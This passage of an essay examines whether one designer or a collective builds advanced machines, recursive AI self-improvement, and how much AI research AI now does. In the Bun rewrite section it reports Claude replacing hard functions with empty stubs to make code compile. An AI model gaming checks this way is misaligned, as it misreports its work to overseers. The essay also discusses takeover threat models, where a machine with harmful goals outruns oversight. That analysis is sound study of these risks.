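For the steel, he followed a 15th-century method, using a chimney pot as a furnace. He thought this was "about the level of technology we can manage when we're acting alone" (quoted in Marketplace, 2009). But he got the method from a book and used hair dryers and a leaf blower to blow air into the furnace. Even so, his iron shattered when he hammered it. He got workable iron only by smelting the ore in a microwave oven, and destroyed three ovens doing it. BP wouldn't give him any crude oil for plastic, so he melted down a discarded baby seat and a tub. He got his nickel from Canadian coins.

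After nine months, Thomas Thwaites had a toaster with 28 parts. It cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the price of the toaster he was copying, according to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*. When he plugged it in, it worked for about half a second before the heating element melted. In Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*, he said he had expected smelting to be easy because "we" had done it for thousands of years, but had realized that "we're not innately smarter than our ancestors".

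Thwaites was one student with no training in metalwork, and a metallurgist would have done better. But he was copying a working toaster, so the design was finished before he started, and he broke his own rules whenever they became impossible to follow. A designer working strictly alone would not have had the microwave, coins or book he used.

Thwaites showed that one person can't easily reproduce a particular toaster, but one person can still make toast with a fork and a fire. Similarly, nobody could design Rubin alone, but that doesn't mean every machine smarter than people has to be as complicated as Rubin.

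### Group size and technology

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a group's technology depends on how many people are learning from each other. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or experiment, and a larger group produces more of these. If *N* people are learning, their average skill changes in each generation by

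−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is nine times β, a group needs about 4,550 people just to keep its skill at the same level. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, even if its members are as clever as anyone else. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from 1,000 people to 2,000 helps only as much as going from 100 to 200.

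Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia its few thousand people apparently stopped making bone tools and catching fish, though they may have done so for reasons other than their small population, such as better food elsewhere. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania to see whether larger populations had more kinds of tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools for fishing and gathering seafood, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But ten societies are a small sample, and Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in technology well.

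In a laboratory experiment, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2014) asked people to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then write instructions for the people who came next. Each condition had ten "generations" of five people. In one condition, each person saw the work and instructions of one member of the previous generation, and in the other, each person saw those of all five members. By the last generation, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one. An earlier experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, in which people made paper airplanes, found no advantage to having more teachers, possibly because a paper airplane is simple enough for someone to work out alone.

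As knowledge accumulates, each newcomer has more to learn before adding anything, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer or by specializing, and specialists need to work with others who know the rest. In a 2009 study of US patents, Jones found that the age at which inventors produced their first invention was rising by about 0.6 years a decade, and that teams were growing by about 17 percent a decade. He had already found, with Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000.

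*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a LessWrong post from about 2013, points out that philosophers, who gain less from working together, have not started writing papers in large groups. The post gives this as a reason to doubt that researchers are adding names to each other's papers just to collect credit.

AI has followed the same trend, only faster. Samuel was the sole author of his 1959 paper on draughts. The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero had 17 authors, and Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models had 3,295. Some of them probably did very little, and companies differ in whom they name as authors. But the list leaves out the people who designed the chips and most of those who wrote the text the models learned from.

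### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the neural-network programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that a brain by itself does very little. He wrote that feral children never acquire language, that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional control over the world. He concluded that most of human intelligence is in books, computers, institutions and other people, and that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". He also concluded that the resulting AIs would be no more able than any of us to develop an AI greater than themselves.

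Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He accepted that any mind needs experience, but denied that this shows it needs a lot, and pointed to AlphaGo Zero's three days of practice. He also thought that the limits of clever humans are poor evidence about machines, because human brains are all so similar. For example, the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon.

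Yudkowsky replied to the claim about civilization by asking what general rule would support it. The rule would have to be that if civilization has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Deep Blue had already disproved that for chess, so Yudkowsky wanted to know what would make building AI different.

One possible answer is that testing a new AI design takes far more computing and time than playing a game of Go. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this when he guessed that computers a thousand times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold, and that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed it up 50-fold. A 50-fold speedup would still fit a year of progress into about a week, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck.

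Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 game in which Kasparov played against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently. But the game is weak evidence about designing machines, because the players had to vote on each move, which can't be split into parts, whereas engineers can divide the work of designing a chip. Kasparov was also not a lone thinker in Chollet's sense, since he had learned from generations of other players, and he admitted to reading his opponents' discussions during the game.

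Chollet was right that people build AI collectively, but he was wrong to infer "no AI can do it" from "no individual human can do it". An AI doesn't have all the limits of an individual person. People can't copy themselves or hand their memories to a colleague, but software can run as many copies as there are computers for. Many copies of an AI could therefore work together to try to match a whole laboratory. Chollet's facts about people don't settle whether they would succeed, because that depends on what the copies can do together.

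### Small groups and single ideas

Before the reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky expected a small group to have a good chance of building AI first. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes him from a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He said that building AI was a matter of finding bright enough researchers and leaving them free to work, and that large numbers of "warm bodies" would not solve it. He also thought that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, because there were vastly more of them in 1970–2010 than in the previous four decades, yet they hadn't brought about more change.

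The post agrees that extra researchers help less than extra time, but attributes this mainly to problems getting harder, which Jones's burden of knowledge would also predict. Its main example is the atomic bomb. One person can have the idea behind a machine without being anywhere near able to design it. Einstein published the equation relating mass and energy in 1905, but building the bomb took another forty years, more basic science, and over 100,000 people. Even so, the philosopher Saul Kripke reported often meeting people who thought Einstein had invented it.

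Even so, ideas from small groups can change what everyone else builds. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams more often turned a field in a new direction, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, came from a 2017 paper with eight authors. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight Nvidia processors, each with about 15 billion transistors. They could develop and test the design because thousands of other people had already made the processors.

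Later events favor the large groups. In the comments on the post, one reader guessed that the easiest way to build general AI would be to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", and the leading companies have since largely done that. Yudkowsky could still be right that the difficult part is a few ideas and that most of the staff scale them up, because we can't tell from a list of 3,295 names how many of those people were indispensable.

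### One programmer and 64 copies of Claude

Current tools let one person do work that recently took a team. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the result looking good.

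He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, had it write a guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to the other 1,445. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons it might be wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The first full draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of it worked yet, and at one stage there were about 16,000 errors to fix before the program could run.

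Sumner watched the workflows and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, some copies of Claude disrupted each other's unfinished work, so he restricted the commands they could use. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

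He read much of the new code, but he can't have checked all of it closely. The change added just over a million lines, which would have taken longer than the 11 days to read at one line a second without sleeping. He relied on Bun's existing tests, which made over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The new version passed them all but still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which runs on Bun. This is some outside confirmation that the new version works well enough to use.

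Piero Scaruffi would presumably give Sumner the credit. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) argues that no machine has ever created a better machine, because people do that, and that the intelligence belongs to the engineer rather than the machine. He traces the engineer's ability back to millions of years of evolution. But if credit passes from the machine to the engineer who made it, it should also pass from the engineer to whatever made him, so there is no reason to stop at Sumner.

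Sumner chose the language, the method and the standard the code had to meet. The old code determined what the program should do. He and his colleagues had written most of that code, although Bun also contains large components by other people. Claude chose nearly all of the new wording. So this was a collaboration between one human and a machine, and Sumner was a lone designer only in the sense that nobody else was supervising. He is much like the student of 2100 who builds an AI in four hours from components that other people made.

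The first version of Bun fits the popular idea of a lone designer better. Sumner wrote it himself in a year, before he had language models to help. But he began by translating part of another programmer's work line by line, and he credits the Zig language with making the project possible.

Translating a program is also easier than designing a new one. Claude could see from the old version what every part should do, and could run the tests to find out when it had failed. Someone designing a machine smarter than people would have no old version to work from and no such tests. The rewrite shows that one person can now direct a very large amount of programming, but not the design of something nobody has built before.

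### Whether the claim about lone designers is true

One person working without other people's tools can make a device that outperforms humans at some task. A stone tied to a string, for example, shows the vertical more accurately than any human eye. One person could even write down a chess program that searches every possible line of play, but would have no computer to run it on. The machines people usually have in mind are beyond a lone designer, because they need electronic computers to do anything impressive within a human lifetime, and nobody could build an electronic computer without other people's tools.

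Modern technology in general, including pencils, toasters and microprocessors, depends on many people's work and tools. People make all of these things, so this dependence is no reason to doubt that they will build AI that is smarter than they are. It would be a reason only if something about AI prevented people from dividing up the work, and thousands of people already divide it up.

Needing other people's tools is also weak evidence of how many people have to cooperate at the end. Millions contributed to the tools that Sumner used, but none of them had to agree to his project, and most will never hear of it. If someone can rent the tools to build a dangerous machine, the number of people who made those tools won't prevent it.

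## How tools are used to build better tools

People have repeatedly used tools to make more accurate ones. If that were impossible, nobody could have made the first accurate tool. Engineers started with hand files and rough castings, and their successors now print circuits with parts less than a ten-thousandth of a millimeter across. The extra accuracy must therefore come from somewhere other than the tools themselves.

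### Plates, screws and compilers

A workshop needs a flat surface to check whether other surfaces are flat. In 1840 the English engineer Joseph Whitworth described how to make one without already having one. A worker takes three roughly flat metal plates, A, B and C, coats A with a thin layer of dye and presses B against it. The dye marks the high spots where the plates touch, and the worker grinds or scrapes them down. After many rounds, A and B touch everywhere.

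Two plates are not enough, because a shallow dome fits a shallow dish. Suppose the center of A is 0.05 mm higher than its edges, and the center of B is 0.05 mm lower. They fit perfectly and neither is flat. If the worker now makes C fit B, C will be a dome like A, and when he puts C against A, the two domes touch only in the middle and rock. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three centers above their edges. Two plates fit when their heights add up to zero, so all three pairs fit only if

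*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0

The first two equations give *a* = *c*, and the third then gives 2*a* = 0. All three heights are therefore zero. (Plates with the same slight twist can also pass, so the worker gives one plate a quarter turn and checks the fit again.)

The finished plates are flatter than any the worker started with, even if he has never seen a flat surface before. Like the locksmith, he has a test that only the right answer passes. But he can't make the plates any flatter once the remaining bumps are too small for the dye to show.

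Screws are harder, because the obvious way to make one is to copy another. In the lathe that the London toolmaker Henry Maudslay built around 1800, a long screw called the lead screw moves the cutting tool along a turning metal rod. The tool copies the lead screw's thread into the rod, including its errors, though the worker can change the gears to make the new thread coarser or finer. One remedy for the errors is a long nut, which grips many threads at once and follows their average position, so an error in one thread hardly moves it. Maudslay made a screw with 50 threads to the inch and a nut a foot long, which gripped 600 threads. If the errors in the threads were independent, averaging over 600 would make the typical error about 24 times smaller. A worker can use such a nut to cut a better screw, then use that as the next lead screw. Averaging doesn't help if every thread is too wide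 by the same amount, so the worker still has to check the screw against a ruler.

Programmers use compilers to build better compilers. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so they can use the old version to build the new one. Suppose the new version produces programs that take 20 percent less time to run. When the old compiler builds it, the result produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old compiler generated its instructions. The programmers then use this slow copy to compile the new version's code again. If the slow copy took 10 minutes to do a job, the second copy takes 8.

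A third round changes nothing. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, test for this by checking that the second and third copies are identical. Until somebody writes a better version, the compiler will still take 8 minutes, however many times it rebuilds itself. For the gains to continue, a better tool also has to help people find the next improvement. A faster compiler helps only slightly with this, by reducing how long programmers wait for their tests.

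### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve searches for the next improvement itself. The user gives it a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. The starting program is typically a naive solution, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs found so far into a prompt and uses Google's Gemini language models to modify them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains that the system uses a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one for better suggestions. An evaluator then runs and scores each new program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system keeps only correct programs with high scores, then repeats the cycle. It also keeps some variety, for example by saving programs of different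 lengths, so it doesn't spend all its time on small changes to a single idea.

This is selection in Ashby's sense, but the candidates come from a language model instead of a noisy vacuum tube. Random changes to a program nearly always break it. A model trained on a lot of code produces fewer useless candidates, so the search is much shorter.

One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a new method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Training a neural network consists largely of such multiplication. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes seven instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles the 4×4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

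Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but we can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices and make the same saving at each level. A 4,096×4,096 matrix has six levels, so the new method takes about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. (Andreas Rosowski had published a method in 2019 that takes only 46. It relies on *xy* being equal to *yx*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be repeated level by level.)

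Other results went into Google's AI systems. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's AI processor, and the change had to pass checks that the circuit still worked. It also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, which made one routine 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that.

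A system that runs on Gemini made Gemini only slightly faster to train. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive savings of 1 percent. Small gains do sometimes add up. The Decoder describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements, averaging about 4.4 percent each, made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement, and the contestants it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models that METR gave budgets of up to $10,000 to speed up an already highly optimized version contributed little.

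Google reported larger gains a year later. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google engineers regularly used the system to design the next TPUs. In two days, it also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These figures come from Google and its customers, who chose which results to publish, so the figures don't show how often the system fails.

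People also do more of the work than "two days" suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out only after seeing the first results.

### The dispute over AI chip layout

Google has also used AI to arrange the large memory blocks on a chip, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. The blocks' positions affect wire length, and so the chip's speed and power use. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues trained a neural network to place the blocks one at a time, scoring each finished layout on wire length and crowding. They reported that in under six hours the network produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, who could take months. Google used some of the network's layouts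 in TPUs.

In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and compared it with others. They found that older techniques often did as well or better, including simulated annealing, which moves blocks at random and gradually stops accepting moves that make the layout worse. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not first trained the network on other chips, had used far less computing power, and had tested it on outdated kinds of chip. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

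Both sides could be right, because the method may work at Google, which has many past designs to train a network on, and work less well elsewhere. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because the TPU designs are secret.

The dispute is over whether a learning system lays out chips better than existing software, such as simulated annealing. Both sides accept that computer programs help with the task. If the learning system doesn't do it better, better AI won't lead to better layouts, and AI won't help improve itself by this particular route.

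### When improvements compound

Suppose *A* measures how good the tools are, and the tools do all the work of improving themselves. A simple model of their progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*r*

The left side is how fast the tools are improving. The exponent *r* measures the returns to improvement, or how much an advance in the tools speeds up the next one. If the tools become twice as good, they improve 2^*r* times as fast. That is about 1.4 times as fast for *r* = 0.5, twice as fast for *r* = 1, and about 2.8 times as fast for *r* = 1.5.

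If *A* starts at 1, the solutions for these three values are (1 + *t*/2)², e^*t* and 1/(1 − *t*/2)².

| *r* | *A* after 1 unit of time | *A* after 1.9 units | *A* after 2 units | Time taken by the first, second and third doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 4 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.69 | 7.39 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |

After one unit of time, the three cases are still similar, with the fastest less than twice as far along as the slowest. They diverge later because each doubling takes longer than the one before when *r* is below 1 and less time when *r* is above 1. In the case above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

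No real tool becomes infinitely good. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time to go around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year. The second then takes about eight and a half months, and the twentieth takes 12 hours. But if each new model takes three months to train and test, only four generations fit in a year, so the equation stops being accurate well before the twentieth doubling. Ord notes that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, so this limit doesn't rule out a very rapid rise.

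The main reason to expect a low *r* is that people make the easy discoveries first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far taken mostly the low-hanging fruit. A post from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, calls it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, where each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. The equation shows that machines could take over all the design work and still improve more and more slowly, so Good went too far when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

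### How strong the loop is now

Companies keep adding researchers and chips while the tools improve, so nobody can read *r* directly from a graph of AI progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. This happens when *r* is above 1.

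In one model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The model represents this loop as the product of three parts. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

1. *How much algorithms improve when research increases.* Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms need about a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability. They assume that research effort, which includes staff and experiments, also triples each year. The two grow at the same rate, so this part is about 1.
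2. *How much research increases when AI becomes more capable.* This is the part they know least about.
3. *How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points.

The product is above 1 only if the second part is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

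Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself, though it has probably been getting stronger.

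The result depends heavily on the assumptions. One estimate they cite has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. With that figure and the same growth in research, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. But they also think the fourfold gain in engineers' productivity is very likely an overestimate, and that such a gain would speed up research by less than four times, because research also needs experiments. Both corrections would weaken the loop.

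In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Much of a gap this size could come from how far we trust the engineers' reports. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that were the true gain over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. He has reason to be cautious about such reports, since in OpenAI's own data its models manage much shorter research tasks than benchmarks suggest.

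Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, but he wrote before METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index behind these scores covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement.

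This is good evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, and the speedup might fade if that growth stopped. The abstract of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate.

### What could stop the loop

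Even if *r* rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose a program has two parts that each take an hour, and AI can speed up only one. However good the AI gets, the program will take at least an hour, so it can never become more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a small example, because the routine it improved took up so little of the training time.

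AI may not be able to speed up the experiments needed to build better AI. About 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand automated researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. They might choose better experiments, but nobody knows how much computing that would save.

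The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about automated research. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has suddenly become very good, because machines can check the answers and practice thousands of times. This is true of some AI research, since a computer can quickly check whether a new version of a routine gives the same answers in less time. But testing whether a new network design works well in a large model may take an expensive training run, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less where checking costs more. Noahpinion also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

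AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term. It might bring great advances in software and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and slow progress in messier work. A system with superhuman skill at writing and breaking software could still do a lot of damage, even if it couldn't run a hospital.

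Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps build more chips. AlphaEvolve has contributed to the first two. A company can improve software within its own data centers, but to make more chips it needs factories, materials and power from thousands of other firms. One company might therefore be able to speed up AI progress a great deal on its own if software improvements are enough, but otherwise it has to wait for the rest of the economy.

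### Whether one project could outrun the rest

*r* also affects how far a leading project gets ahead. Suppose one project starts with tools 10 percent better than another's, and neither learns from the other. After 1.5 units of time, the lead has shrunk to about 6 percent if *r* is 0.5, is still 10 percent if *r* is 1, and has grown to 51 percent if *r* is 1.5. After 1.9 units, if *r* is 1.5, the leader's tools are about 200 times as good as the other project's. But if the projects share all their improvements, their tools stay about equally good whatever *r* is.

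Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, a few months after sophiesdad's comments there. Yudkowsky expected that a machine able to improve its own design could leave everyone else far behind, perhaps within weeks or less. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If the number had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. He thought a small improvement in an AI system could similarly start a rapid rise, and that only the project that made it would benefit.

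In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from the same year, Hanson observed that farming and then industry had each made the economy grow far faster than before. If another change of that size came, he thought, the world economy might double every week to every month instead of about every 15 years. But he expected the growth to be spread widely, because he thought useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and firms buy, copy and build on each other's work. No single project, in his view, would have enough innovations to overtake the rest of the world.

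Vinding also expects the whole economy to improve together, and he treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as equivalent to whether the economy can. He is more doubtful, though, that growth will speed up. He quotes Naam's 2010 example of Intel using computers to design faster chips, which go into faster computers that help design the next chips. Intel's growth slowed even though this loop ran for decades. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, hardware and energy would become the bottleneck.

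Intel is a weaker precedent than it looks because it sold its chips to everyone, so its competitors could buy the same faster computers that its own engineers used. If a company keeps its best AI model for its own researchers, its competitors can't use that model in their work.

Events since then partly support each side. AlphaEvolve spread much as Hanson would expect. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems that followed it: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another within months of Google's announcement, and that system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google offered AlphaEvolve itself to some of its cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

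The best current tools are less widely shared. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic involved models the company had not released. Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from the published review. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, the company knows things its competitors don't yet. That could let a lead grow for a while, though employees change jobs and other companies may make the same discoveries.

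If Yudkowsky is right, the danger comes mainly from the first project to build a machine smarter than humans. If that machine had harmful goals, nobody else would have a machine strong enough to stop it, and people might have no chance to learn from the mistake. They would have to get the design right beforehand, and outside observers would have to watch the leading companies' internal work, because by the time a product came out it could be too late.

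Hanson and Vinding think a machine that tried to seize power would face many people with machines almost as good. Vinding adds that in a more technologically advanced society, the machine would have to master more technology before it could take over, and people would know more about its limits and risks. Mistakes would more often be local, and others could correct them. But many people would also have access to dangerous tools, and competition could push all of them to hand over control to machines. Growth could also be fast even if it were spread widely. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 24 times in the two years it might take to pass a law, and end up nearly 17 million times larger.

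Speed is therefore a danger on both views. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Transformer that it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks from AI emerge. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 20 of 25 AI experts rated the automation of AI research a "severe and urgent" risk. Noahpinion doubts that slowing down would help much, since halving the rate of progress might only move an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037. Whether five years would be enough depends on how people used them, but they could at least measure the second part of Cunningham and colleagues' loop, which is now estimated largely from engineers' guesses about their own productivity.

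## How much of the work of building AI people still do

The commenter who brought up the microprocessor in 2008 predicted that machines smarter than humans would come only from people and existing machines working together. sophiesdad expected people to stop contributing one machine earlier. So far the commenter has been right, since people and machines together produced Deep Blue, AlphaGo Zero and today's leading language models, and no machine has yet designed its successor alone. But a collaboration in which people do half of the designing is very different from one in which they type a sentence and wait. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how they divide the work between people and machines.

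### Who writes the code

*When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's main codebase. Before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January that it was between 70 and 90 percent. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may be slightly too low, because other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

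Even if Claude writes a high share of the code, people may not be writing less than before. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of those lines, the other 20 percent would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. Not all of that 20 percent is handwritten, and at least one employee had written no code for about five months. But Claude could reach 80 percent just by adding work that nobody used to do. In April 2026, for example, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude the errors would probably still be there.

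Lines of code are also a poor measure of who designed something. For decades, compilers have written nearly all the instructions that processors run, but people still credit programmers with designing the software. Claude makes many choices that a compiler can't, since an engineer can give it a vague problem and let it choose the method. Claude's share of the design depends on which choices the engineer still makes.

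### Who leads the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which it calls a prototype. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

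Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1 percent in March.) More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, which it sorted into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. Claude may overrate its own work, but if Anthropic rated February and August in the same way, that bias would raise both figures, so the increase is more reliable than either figure.

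A program can also "lead" the work without choosing its goal or the standard for judging the result. The deputy head's timetabling program would probably reach AL4, since she types in the rules, the program does nearly everything else, and she looks over the result. But she decided that the school needed a new timetable and what would make it acceptable.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labor in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of their own. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers,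 and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

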